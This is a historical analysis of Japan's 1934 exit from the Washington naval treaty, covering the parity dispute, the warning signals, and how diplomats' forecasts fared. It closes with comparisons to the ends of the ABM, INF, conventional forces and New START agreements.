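Japan's demand for parity left the two sides much further apart than in 1930, when Japan had missed its overall target by only 1,290 tons. Equality with the United States would have meant closing a gap of 159,150 tons between the two countries' allowances in the London classes, or 423,150 tons including battleships and aircraft carriers.

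| Where the powers set the common upper limit | Change in US allowance (tons) | Change in Japanese allowance (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| At Japan's existing total, 763,050 | −423,150 | 0 |
| Halfway, 974,625 | −211,575 | +211,575 |
| At the American total, 1,186,200 | 0 | +423,150 |

The table counts treaty allowances, not the ships each country had. A common ceiling anywhere between the two totals would end the United States' legal advantage. A ceiling above 1,186,200 tons would also make the allowances equal, but it would let both navies grow.

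In 1930 the negotiators could trade a low Japanese share in one class of ship for a higher share in another, because both sides accepted that the numbers would differ and were arguing about how much. Once Japan rejected any difference in the ceilings, they could no longer reach a compromise by conceding two or three percentage points. A country's shift from asking for a larger share to claiming equality as a right is therefore a stronger warning than an increase in the share it asks for.

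The British tried to separate the principle of equality from its practical effect. In early November the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, offered a treaty whose preamble would recognise that all the powers had equal sovereign rights, while each accepted a maximum building programme based on existing levels. Japan would gain formal recognition of its equality but keep roughly its existing share of ships. Hull summarised the offer for Grew in the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*.

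By 23 November Matsudaira had replied that Japan still wanted a common upper limit and, according to the record published by the Office of the Historian, would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance". He added that Japan would not in practice build up to the limit, so the two sides may have been closer on expected fleet sizes than they appeared. But Britain was offering Japan equal status without equal limits, while Japan wanted equal limits and would only promise to keep a smaller fleet. The United States would have had to give up Japan's treaty obligation in exchange for an assurance that the next Japanese cabinet could drop.

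The refusal is also evidence about why Japan wanted parity. On 31 October, Davis had told the Japanese that Americans found it hard to see how a smaller navy harmed national prestige, and had compared the American army with the Japanese one. Matsudaira traced Japanese resentment to the American Immigration Act of 1924, which had excluded Japanese immigrants. He said Japan saw the act as an attempt to brand its people as inferior. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) quotes Roosevelt's reply that this was "nothing more or less than a smoke screen".

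Oh thinks status mattered but humiliation alone cannot explain the timing. Japan had suffered a similar rebuff in 1919, when the powers rejected its racial equality clause at Versailles, yet it accepted the ratios in 1922, stayed in the treaty after the 1924 act and signed again in 1930. Its leaders had agreed to trade some naval strength for standing among the great powers. In Oh's account, that consensus collapsed in the early 1930s, when the Depression discredited the policies that went with it.

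This explanation fits the dates better than wounded pride does, but it is harder to separate from changes inside the navy, where the officers who believed in the bargain were losing their posts in the same years. The navy also wanted legal freedom as well as recognition. If recognition had been all Japan wanted, Simon's preamble ought to have mattered more to it.

On 22 November, US Secretary of State Hull told Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, to give Japan no encouragement to expect concessions, so that the Japanese would have to denounce the treaty "solely on their own responsibility" (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*). If Hirota had meant what he said in September, a softer line would not have prevented the notice. By 5 December, France and Italy had both declined Japan's invitation to give notice too.

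On 19 December the Privy Council passed the resolution (JACAR, *Resolution of Privy Council, 1, Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation*, 1934). Senior officers sent the news by wireless to every squadron and naval base (Waikato Times, *Washington Treaty*, 1934). The London talks adjourned the same day. On 28 December Yamamoto, apparently on his own initiative, was still discussing technical questions with the American admiral William Standley to see whether limits on some classes of ship might continue.

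Ambassador Saito delivered the notice in Washington the next day, with a message that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratio system and to abolish aggressive warships or limit them as far as possible. In his public reply, printed by the Office of the Historian, Hull defended limits on a "proportionate basis," saying that each power had accepted them voluntarily and with no loss of sovereignty.

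### How much warning each signal gave

The cabinet's decision came 113 days before the notice, so a signal's lead time is almost four months shorter for someone who hoped to change Japan's mind than for someone who only wanted to predict the notice. The table gives both lead times, rounded to the nearest month, or in days where the interval is under three months.

| Signal | Date | Could outsiders see it? | Lead time to the decision (7 September 1934) | Lead time to the notice (29 December 1934) |
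|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy advises the emperor against extending the limits | 23 July 1930 | No | 49 months | 53 months |
| Fight over the London treaty ends in ratification | 2 October 1930 | Yes | 47 months | 51 months |
| Gunman shoots Hamaguchi | 14 November 1930 | Yes | 46 months | 49 months |
| Naval officers kill Inukai | 15 May 1932 | Yes | 28 months | 31 months |
| Newspapers list the ships in Japan's second programme | July 1933 | Yes | 14 months | 17 months |
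| Naval defendants attack the ratio at their trial | August 1933 | Yes | 13 months | 16 months |
| Araki's interview | 19 August 1933 | Yes | 13 months | 16 months |
| New ordinance on the Naval General Staff | 27 September 1933 | Partly | 11 months | 15 months |
| Hirota questions all ratios in the Diet | 31 January 1934 | Yes | 7 months | 11 months |
| Most of the treaty's naval supporters have lost their posts | 31 March 1934 | Yes, by tracking names | 5 months | 9 months |
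| Press reports of a claim to equality | Late April 1934 | Yes | 4 months | 8 months |
| Imperial Bar Association calls for notice | 20 July 1934 | Yes | 49 days | 5 months |
| Foreign Office spokesman threatens notice | 29 August 1934 | Yes | 9 days | 4 months |
| Yamamoto's announcement in the American press | 11 October 1934 | Yes | 34 days too late | 79 days |
| Japan presents the common upper limit to the Americans | 24 October 1934 | Yes | 47 days too late | 66 days |
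| American diplomats learn of the invitation to joint notice | 3 December 1934 | Diplomats only | 87 days too late | 26 days |
| Privy Council approves the notice | 19 December 1934 | Yes | 103 days too late | 10 days |

From Yamamoto's announcement onward, the signals that Japan would leave were nearly certain to prove right, but they came too late for anyone trying to save the treaty. The signals of 1930–32 left years to act but gave little indication of whether or when Japan would leave.

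The government may have decided before September. Grew reported on 14 June that the ministries disagreed, so it could have decided at any point in the following 85 days. If it did so in mid-June, Hirota's statement gave 134 days of warning instead of 219, and the Bar Association was asking for something that ministers had already decided to do.

When Foreign Minister Hirota questioned the ratios in the Diet, he gave probably the most useful public signal to a government that wanted to keep Japan in the treaty. Katō Kanji had claimed equality for years while Japan kept to the ratios, but Hirota had authority over the treaties. His statement also concerned the treaty directly and came about seven months before the cabinet settled the question. However, a foreign minister seeking a better ratio could have said the same thing, and one case cannot show how often such a statement leads to a new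 bargain instead of an exit.

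## 1933–1935: What foreign governments saw and what they predicted

British and American officials noticed most of the public signals soon after they appeared, but until September 1934 they mainly prepared to refuse Japan a better ratio. Once they knew that Japan would leave the treaty, several expected it to come back and bargain.

### Preparing for the wrong demand

The American naval attaché in Tokyo had concluded from the naval trial of August 1933 that Japan was unlikely to accept another treaty without practical parity. His superiors were slower to plan for that. On 22 January 1934 Ambassador Joseph Grew sent a report on Japan's attitude to the coming conference. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, he reported that the navy was trying to reach the strongest possible position by the time the conference met. The navy would have done this whether it meant to bargain or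 to leave.

A much blunter signal came five days later. *Parity Demanded* (1934), a cable from Tokyo printed in the Ashburton Guardian, reported that the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, had told the Diet that Japan would serve notice on the powers within the year and that defence required parity. He said this eleven months before Japan gave notice, and a year before his better-known speeches of 1935. But the notice he described was a demand to change the ratios, not to end the treaty. Four days later the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, told the Diet that Japan had not decided its policy. A foreign reader of both statements had to guess which minister spoke for the cabinet.

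Early in 1934 Atherton, the American chargé in London, reported a warning from the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald. If Britain and the United States refused to revise the ratio, MacDonald said, Japan would claim that the London treaty ended in 1935 and would build freely, and he asked, "What then?" He had the year wrong, since the London limits ran to the end of 1936, but Japan did later build freely. His forecast also implied that a better ratio might keep Japan in. That may still have been true in January, but by September Hirota was saying privately that no concession would be enough.

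In March MacDonald wanted Britain and the United States to take a common stand against any increase in Japan's ratio. On 18 June, according to the Office of the Historian, American and British negotiators in London decided to recommend that neither country accept even a minor change in the ratio without consulting the other. Earlier that month the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, had passed on an assurance from the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, that Japan had made no official claim to a higher ratio. The assurance was literally true, but about three months later the Japanese cabinet decided to end the treaty, whatever the other powers offered.

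### The attaché's forecast of 7 September

The best forecast in the American files came from Fred Rogers, the naval attaché in Tokyo. According to the World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, he wrote to Washington on 7 September 1934 that Japan would demand equality with Britain and the United States. In the same message, he predicted that Japan would denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year to clear the way for a new treaty based on equality. Japan demanded equality on 24 October and denounced the treaty on 29 December.

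The forecast can be partly traced to an official record. The Office of the Historian lists a memorandum by the attaché, number 219, with the same date. According to its one-line summary, the memorandum reported how Japan had formulated and adopted its naval policy, and Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku was on his way to London with the plan. The summary confirms that the attaché was reporting a policy already adopted, but it does not mention denunciation, for which the later account is the only source.

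The remark about Yamamoto is odd because The Spectator's *The Voice of the Generals* (1934), published on 5 October, describes him as passing through Seattle, and a voyage across the Pacific took about two weeks. The attaché may have meant only that the navy had chosen Yamamoto to carry the plan, or he may have finished the memorandum after the date on it. Even if he finished it two weeks late, he gave Washington more than three months' warning of the notice.

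The attaché's memorandum was closer to a report of the decision than a prediction of it, because he dated it the day the cabinet settled the policy. How he knew is unclear, but the embassy had contacts in the navy. In June it had cabled home some remarks on policy by a Captain Shimomura of the Naval General Staff, and the attaché talked to Shimomura again in the autumn. His success probably owed more to good sources than to any interpretation of murders, retirements or shipbuilding.

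### Yoshida's message and Okada's appointment

On 11 September, four days after the attaché's memorandum, Yoshida Shigeru called on Grew. Yoshida was a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the son-in-law of Count Makino, one of the emperor's closest advisers. He said that Hirota had authorised him the day before to reassure the American and British ambassadors that Japan's position at the conference would not necessarily be as rigid as the harsh tone of the Japanese press suggested.

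Yoshida explained that the elder statesman Saionji had picked Admiral Okada as prime minister in July because he wanted the naval conference to succeed, and because Okada had helped bring the London treaty through its crisis in 1930. He said that Okada and Hirota thought much alike, and that Ōsumi was not far from them, though he had to placate a strong group of uncompromising admirals.

This was good evidence, because Okada had mediated within the navy in 1930 and Yoshida was well placed to know Saionji's motives. Japan still gave notice under Okada. In 1930 Okada had worked with a Navy Ministry that wanted the treaty and could settle the figures. By 1934 the men who had run that ministry had lost their posts, and the Naval General Staff drafted proposals on the size of the fleet. Okada's appointment showed what Saionji wanted, but Saionji could no longer get it by choosing the prime minister.

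The message also contained reasons for doubting it. Yoshida explained that Hirota could not deliver it himself because he was not free to act until the Navy Ministry had made its plans. Yoshida remarked that "minorities have sometimes won out over majorities" and warned Grew against too much optimism. He also said that Hirota had been downhearted two weeks earlier but had cheered up after the last cabinet meeting. If that was the meeting of 7 September, Hirota was encouraged by the same decision that the attaché had just reported as a coming exit. Hirota was not necessarily lying. He may have thought that the navy would let him negotiate a new treaty once the old one was gone.

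The embassy kept looking for a moderate policy behind the public one. On 13 September it forwarded a letter from Yoshida, which it took to mean that the budget might decide what Japan did. In October it reported more evidence for this reading and advised Washington on how Japanese officials passed information, so that Washington could judge the material it sent.

On 25 September Hirota himself told the American chargé, Neville, that the Washington treaty should be allowed to expire in 1936. It could expire then only if some power gave notice by the end of 1934, so Hirota was in effect announcing that Japan would give notice.

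Hirota added that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one. He hoped that no power would increase its total tonnage above its level on 1 January 1937. Such a freeze would have kept Japan's fleet smaller than the American one. It would probably still have suited Japan better than the old ratio, because many of the ships the United States was entitled to build would not have been finished by then.

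By the end of September the embassy had heard from both its own attaché and the foreign minister, Hirota, that the treaty was finished. Hirota's reassurance was about what Japan would do afterwards.

More reassurance followed. *Jingoists of Japan*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, describes an article that the former prime minister Saitō Makoto wrote for an American newspaper. He attacked jingoists in all countries and said that the London talks must succeed. Two days later, according to another report in the archive, the Japanese delegation in London denied rumours that Japan was proposing a ratio of 5:4:4 and said that it opposed any ratio system. On 27 November Matsudaira told the American delegate, Norman Davis, that his instructions were to keep the talks going and prevent a breakdown. Saitō and Yoshida no longer held the offices that had given their views weight,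 and Hirota and Matsudaira did not control the navy. All four may have been sincere, but none of them could commit the people who made the decisions.

### How widely people foresaw the exit

Trotter (1974), in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934*, finds that the British government seriously considered a non-aggression pact with Japan that autumn, partly to restrain the Japanese navy's demands. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, wrote to Simon about his proposals on 1 September. Simon replied on the 7th, the day the cabinet in Tokyo made its decision. Yoshida's mission to London in November disappointed the British. Trotter judges that Britain needed to keep treaties that Japan could not safely renew. The British government's interest in a pact shows that it took the danger seriously but thought the right offer might still change the result.

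On 18 October Simon told Davis that the British did not know how far Japan would go in proposing changes and would have to wait to find out. He may have meant the details of the Japanese scheme. Japan's position on the treaty itself was already fairly clear, since The Spectator had reported two weeks earlier that Yamamoto had "mentioned again" that Japan would no doubt denounce it. Papers Past's *Naval Parleys* predicted that Yamamoto would give notice when he reached London in mid-October, but Japan gave it ten weeks later. It also gave the required notice as one year, when the treaty required two. On 20 October the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934) called denunciation "the general expectation". Five days later the State Department concluded from the publicity the Japanese were giving their case that they were preparing to walk out.

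When Japan gave notice, The Times of London wrote that the move was "none the less grave because it was universally foreseen", in a comment carried by the Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Treaty* (1935). TIME agreed that Japan had acted "as all the world had long expected it to do", though "long" sounds like hindsight. These descriptions are fair from October onwards but too strong for June, when two governments were agreeing on how to refuse a change in the ratio.

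Newsweek did something similar on 5 January 1935, in a passage reprinted by the World War II Multimedia Database. It listed the propaganda and the murders of Hamaguchi and Inukai as steps towards the notice, and said that assassins had killed both men for favouring a conciliatory foreign policy. Inukai, however, had led the party that attacked the London treaty, so his death was a less clear signal than it seemed in hindsight.

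The Times itself thought the hope of a new treaty was "by no means impossible of fulfilment", since all three powers had negotiated with such frankness and goodwill. Hirota encouraged that hope on 21 January 1935. According to a cable in Papers Past, he told the Diet that Japan did not intend to increase its armaments and looked forward to a new agreement.

### Grew's dispatch of 27 December 1934

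Grew wrote his fullest assessment two days before Japan gave notice. He already knew the notice was coming, so he was trying to predict what Japan would do next. The dispatch reached Washington on 16 January 1935, and Hull sent it to the president six days later (State Department, *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*).

The observations in Grew's dispatch were mostly alarming:

- Young officers of the 3rd Infantry Regiment and students at the Military Academy had reportedly planned in November to assassinate several high officials, Count Makino among them. Grew had heard of a second plot, against politicians at the opening of the Diet. He could not substantiate either, but doubted that there could be so much smoke without some fire.
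- Military propaganda had produced a "swashbuckling temper" that could take Japan to any extreme. Liberal opinion existed but was "inarticulate and largely impotent".
- The press insisted that Japan could not defend itself with less than parity, and boasted that its navy was already stronger than the American one.
- The army and navy would take about 47 per cent of the 1935–36 budget of ¥2.19 billion, or just over ¥1 billion. Grew put the national debt expected in 1936 at ¥9.88 billion, almost as much as the whole national income of 1930.

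The warning about violence proved correct in February 1936, when troops from the same regiment joined an army mutiny in Tokyo and some of the rebels tried to kill Makino.

Grew concluded from this evidence that "Japan will under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments", though he called this guesswork. He expected Japan to make new proposals within two years. He thought Japan would see that the Americans were serious and seek a compromise once the United States had built its fleet up to the treaty limits, and probably not before.

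He argued that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build to its treaty limits, so proving the assumption false should change the policy. He also argued that Japan was too poor to keep up with the United States and Britain, and that its leaders, who had taught the public to demand parity, were skilled enough at propaganda to change the public's mind.

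In the first two arguments, Japan is a single government weighing costs. But in the same dispatch Grew wrote that the armed forces were "perfectly capable" of overriding the government and committing national hara-kiri. He also reported the Dutch minister's opinion that the navy might one day seize Guam regardless of the consequences, though Grew himself thought this unlikely. If officers could override ministers, a cost that ministers thought unbearable might not stop the officers. The 47 per cent could show that Japan had no money left for a naval race, as Grew thought, or that the cabinet could no longer refuse the services what they asked for.

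Grew's three senior advisers read the dispatch separately and agreed with all of it, including its forecast. One of them was the naval attaché, whose office had been right about the exit in September.

The forecast was reasonable at the time. British and Japanese delegates in London had just sketched building programmes for 1937–42, which the World War II Multimedia Database sets out.

| New ships, 1937–42 | Britain | Japan |
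|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 131,000 | 60,000 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| Submarines (tons) | 17,500 | 60,000 |

Japan would have built a third as many capital ships as Britain and almost the same combined tonnage in the three lightest classes (180,000 against 186,000). A government determined to match the British fleet ship for ship would not have considered this. But Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility for the Japanese figures and were only taking them home for study.

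Officials in Washington reasoned much as Grew did. In an Anglo-American conversation published by the Office of the Historian, the Americans argued that if Japan denounced the treaty and went home without gaining anything, the powers might meet later "on a different basis".

### The moderate admirals and what followed

By June 1935 Grew thought he could see the change beginning. He reported on 27 June that Admiral Kobayashi Seizō had told the naval attaché on the 24th that a conference that year could not produce a treaty, and that the powers should wait a year or two before making a real attempt. Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō also thought it a bad year for Japan to negotiate. Grew described the two men, along with Admirals Nagano and Nakamura, as broad-minded senior officers who hoped to soften the demands of younger men. He believed that Katō Kanji, Suetsugu, Takahashi and Yamamoto backed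 the younger men.

Grew carefully distinguished the two groups' motives for wanting delay. The moderates hoped that younger officers would come to see the danger of having no treaty, while the others hoped that Congress would not fund the American ships. A request for delay therefore did not show which group was winning. Grew was less reliable in assigning admirals to the groups. Yamamoto had spent the day before the notice exploring, apparently on his own initiative, whether some limits could survive.

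The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. On 12 January 1936 Tokyo told its delegates to propose the common upper limit once more and to leave if the others rejected it. They left three days later. Nagano, who led the delegation, was navy minister by the end of the year. Kobayashi had retired in March. Grew was probably right that both men were more cautious than Katō, but their caution had no visible effect on what Japan did.

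The remaining powers signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, provided that Japan accepted the limit too. That December Grew reported that Nagano was defending a third building programme. Nagano said that it did not aim at parity in numbers, and that the navy would keep its plans secret because publishing them would drag Japan into a naval competition. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo suspected that Japan planned battleships of up to 50,000 tons, which might make existing ones obsolete and so give Japan equality in quality. The British had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. *Yamato*, which Japan laid down in November 1937, did carry guns slightly larger than 18 inches.

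Even then the British ambassador told Grew that Japan would try to get some kind of naval agreement in 1937. According to a State Department telegram, Yoshida, by now ambassador in London, could not get an answer from his government about the 14-inch limit, so the British prepared to ask formally in Tokyo. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that early in 1938 the Japanese ambassador asked the Foreign Office what assurances about building would make it unnecessary for the other powers to exceed their own limits. This exchange came closest to the compromise Grew had expected, but it took place more than three years after his dispatch, when Japan was already building *Yamato*.

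### Scoring the forecasts

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1934 | Ōsumi, in the Ashburton Guardian | Japan will serve notice within the year, demanding new ratios | Right about notice; Japan ended the treaty instead of asking to amend it |
| Early 1934 | MacDonald | Japan will build freely if refused a better ratio | Right about the building; a better ratio would not have been enough by September |
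| 16 July 1934 | Daily Herald | Parity, or Japan denounces both treaties | Right about the Washington treaty; the London limits needed no notice |
| 7 September 1934 | Rogers | Demand for equality, and notice by the end of the year | Right |
| 11 September 1934 | Yoshida, for Hirota | Japan less rigid than its press | Wrong about the ratios |
| 25 September 1934 | Hirota | Treaty to end; no navy equal to the American one | Right about the treaty; Japan sought larger ships in place of equal numbers |
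| 27 December 1934 | Grew | No naval race; a compromise once America has built to its limits | First part wrong; second part never properly tested |
| 30 December 1934 | The Times | A new treaty "by no means impossible" | Wrong for Japan; the other powers signed one |
| December 1936 | British ambassador in Tokyo | Japan will seek an agreement in 1937 | Wrong for 1937; a tentative inquiry in early 1938 |

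The table is not a fair sample because it includes only forecasts that survived. People who expected Japan to stay had little reason to bring it up later, so the table may overstate how well observers predicted the exit. Still, forecasts of the exit were much more accurate than forecasts of what Japan would do afterwards, even when the same embassy made both.

Grew's second prediction, that Japan would compromise after the United States had completed its treaty fleet, had not been tested when Japan committed itself to the *Yamato* class, because the fleet was still incomplete. Nobody can say what Japan would have done if Congress had funded the ships sooner. Grew was also right that Japan could not afford to match American numbers, but he does not seem to have considered that it might secretly build a few ships more powerful than any the treaties had allowed.

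Japan's exit was easier to predict than its conduct after 1936. The exit was a single act with a deadline fixed in 1922, and by the autumn of 1934 the government had decided on it and its officials were saying so. Japan's later conduct depended on ships that the navy had not finished designing, on votes in the US Congress and on which admirals held office. Hirota answered diplomats' questions about these matters, but he did not control the building programme.

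## 1936–2026: The same signals before other arms agreements ended

Japan's exit is only one case, and some of the signals may have preceded it by chance, so this section compares it with four later agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and left it in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. None of the five Japanese signals appeared clearly in all four cases, and violence against a treaty's supporters did not appear in any of them.

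### How the four agreements ended

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only limited defences against each other's long-range missiles. A country that could not defend itself against retaliation had less reason to strike first, and its rival had less reason to build extra missiles to overwhelm its defences. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001.

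The earliest sign was a change in the American bureaucracy. Since 1961 a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had reported directly to the president. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish it, and in 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to merge it into the State Department. This is the nearest American parallel to the retirements in the Japanese navy. Most of the agency's staff kept their careers, but after it closed in 1999, no independent body inside the government had the job of arguing for arms treaties.

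In July 1999 a new law made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Its supporters were worried about missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade a nationwide defence against anyone. Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. On 1 May 2001 Bush said in a speech that the United States needed to move beyond the treaty's constraints. Construction came last, and the first five interceptors were in their Alaskan silos by the end of 2004, two and a half years after the treaty ended.

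The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The same year John Bolton, a former official who had helped to end the ABM Treaty, argued in a newspaper article that the INF Treaty constrained the United States in East Asia while leaving China free to build such missiles. In late 2017 Congress authorised research on an American missile of the banned range, and the treaty permitted this research as long as nobody tested the missile. In January 2018 the Trump administration named China as a strategic competitor in a new defence strategy, and that April Bolton became national security adviser. President Trump said in October that he would leave the treaty. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and tested a ground-launched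 cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended that August.

Russia suspended its INF obligations in early 2019, within weeks of the American notice of withdrawal, not in 2025 as ASPI Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* (2026) says. In 2025 Russia dropped a voluntary promise not to be the first to deploy missiles the treaty had banned.

The conventional forces treaty of 1990 capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved a year later, and in November 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with national limits. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, but Russia denied that the treaty required this. The dispute had lasted more than seven years when President Vladimir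 Putin announced a moratorium on the treaty on 26 April 2007. He signed the suspension on 14 July, and when it took effect in December, Russia stopped accepting inspections and exchanging data. Russia's total holdings were below its limits, so it had not been building up.

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties could extend its ten-year term once, by five years, and did so in February 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and in August 2022 it told the United States that it would not allow inspections to resume. The United States declared Russia in breach on 31 January 2023, and Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February. Monica Duffy Toft, a professor of international politics, told Tufts Now that Russia claimed to be keeping to the numerical limits after that, but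 that nobody could verify this independently.

The table counts lead times to the formal act: notice in the two American cases and suspension in the two Russian ones.

| Signal | ABM Treaty (13 December 2001) | Conventional forces treaty (14 July 2007) | INF Treaty (2 February 2019) | New START (21 February 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against supporters | None | None | None | None |
| Supporters lose control of posts | Agency's closure agreed, 56 months | None visible | Bolton appointed, 10 months | None visible |
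| New doctrine | Missile defence law, 29 months | None clear | Defence strategy names China, 12 months | Nuclear threats over Ukraine, 12 months |
| Officials' language | Bush's speech, 7 months | Putin's speech, 79 days | Trump's announcement, 105 days | Nothing as explicit |
| Building | After the exit | None above the limits | American research funded, 14 months | Putin unveils new weapons, 60 months |
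| Disputed compliance | None still open | Troops in Georgia and Moldova, 92 months | Russian cruise missile, 54 months | American finding of breach, 21 days |
| Halted inspections | Treaty had none | 5 months too late | Ended on schedule in 2001 | Russia refuses, 6 months |

The most explicit statements gave less warning than Hirota's speech of January 1934, which came eleven months before Japan's notice. Putin's speech of April 2007 and Trump's remarks of October 2018 were close to announcements of exit, and left the other side weeks or months to respond to a decision the speaker had apparently already made. Bush's speech was more like Hirota's, because he rejected the idea behind the treaty but left open what would replace it.

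The longer lead times depend partly on the choice of starting date. For example, one could date the American turn against the ABM Treaty to 1999, to the Republican campaign for missile defence in the mid-1990s or to Ronald Reagan's 1983 speech on the subject.

The length of the warning also depends on which event counts as the end of an agreement. Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty almost sixteen years before it formally left in November 2023. The halt in inspections gave a very long warning of the formal exit, but no warning of when Russia would stop observing the treaty, which was the event that mattered to its neighbours.

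New START also resembled the naval treaties in having a deadline written into its text. Toft points out that it had a fixed term and no automatic renewal. The parties used their only extension in 2021, so the treaty would end on 5 February 2026 unless they negotiated a new agreement, and observers could see that no negotiation was under way.

### Agreements that survived the same signals

The ABM Treaty looked weaker in 1985 than it did in 1999. On 23 March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for the kind of nationwide missile defence that the treaty was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles when the first American ones arrived in Western Europe. In October 1985 American officials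 announced a new reading of the treaty under which they could test defences in space. An observer would have recorded a new doctrine, hostile language, a build-up and a serious dispute over compliance, yet the treaty lasted until 2002.

The difference seems to be who could stop an exit and what its consequences would have been. In the 1980s Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the older reading of the treaty. The Soviet Union could also have answered an American missile defence with thousands more warheads. It returned to the talks in 1985, and in 1989 it admitted that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. By 2001 most Democrats in Congress had accepted some form of missile defence, and Russia had been through a decade of economic decline. Michael McFaul, who later became the American ambassador in Moscow, and James Goldgeier wrote in 2003 that Bush could threaten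 to leave because Russia was too weak to do anything about it.

Crises between the two governments were an even poorer guide. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, points out that the governments discussed a limited nuclear test ban during the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. They opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) during the Vietnam War, while both were building nuclear and conventional weapons on a huge scale. In May 1972 they signed the first SALT agreements even though American bombers were attacking North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The next agreement, SALT II, never came into force. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after signing it, and Reagan campaigned against it, but both sides largely kept to its limits for several years.

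Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had no visible effect on New START either. Inspections and data exchanges continued for six more years. Mikhail Troitskiy, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy, told Tufts Now that "treaties rarely survive" when the broader political relationship collapses. This describes 2022 well, but 2014 and 1983 much less well. If "collapse" means a breakdown bad enough to end treaties, the claim is true by definition. Bonin argues that hostility matters only when combined with the military balance and how far the two sides agree about what nuclear weapons are for. If he is right, an observer who tracks only hostility should expect many false alarms.

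Political violence like that in Tokyo in 1932 has also been a false warning. On 31 July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Less than three weeks later, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, who had signed it. The coup failed. Fear that Moscow would lose control of its nuclear weapons led the first President Bush to withdraw thousands of American short-range nuclear weapons that autumn and to invite Gorbachev to do the same. START I survived the end of the Soviet Union and entered into force in December 1994.

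New START fits the pattern less well, because it was extended in 2021 although almost every signal in 2019 and 2020 was negative. The Trump administration left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. Bolton said in 2019 that an extension was unlikely. In June 2020 the American negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States would consider one only in select circumstances, including progress towards a deal that covered China, and China refused to take part. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and the two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

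The signals may well have been right about the Trump administration's intentions, but it lost an election before the deadline, so in a simple count this was a false alarm. A signal of a government's intentions is useful only while that government, or a similar one, is in office. An election could not have saved naval limitation in the same way in 1934, because it would not have changed who ran Japan's Naval General Staff.

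### Disputed compliance and halted inspections

The naval treaties did not provide for inspections, and no dispute over cheating came close to ending them before 1935. Disputes over inspections and cheating could serve as warning signs only under the later nuclear and conventional arms treaties.

Accusations of cheating came years before the end of two of the four treaties, but they are a poor guide to timing. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that the Soviet Union and Russia have ignored agreements whenever they became inconvenient, while the United States has kept to the letter and even the supposed spirit of them. Dodge is a critic of arms control and wants American negotiators to stop assuming that rivals will comply. If Moscow was in breach of one treaty or another for most of the past fifty years, a compliance dispute was nearly always under way, so it was little help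 in predicting whether a treaty would end that year or the next. Dodge doesn't draw this conclusion herself.

The state accused of cheating is also not always the one that leaves. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and then the United States withdrew. No compliance dispute remained before the ABM exit, because the Soviet Union had settled the one over Krasnoyarsk twelve years earlier. Someone who looked only for Russian cheating would have missed the ABM exit and expected Russia to be the one to leave the INF Treaty.

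The date of an accusation can also mislead. By the American account, Russia began testing the forbidden missile in the late 2000s, but the United States did not say so publicly until 2014. Keith Payne, in a foreword to Dodge's paper, says that American governments avoid such charges to protect the negotiating process. Governments may also wait because the evidence is weak or because they want to protect an intelligence source. Because of these delays, a public charge gives less warning of an agreement's end than the violation itself would.

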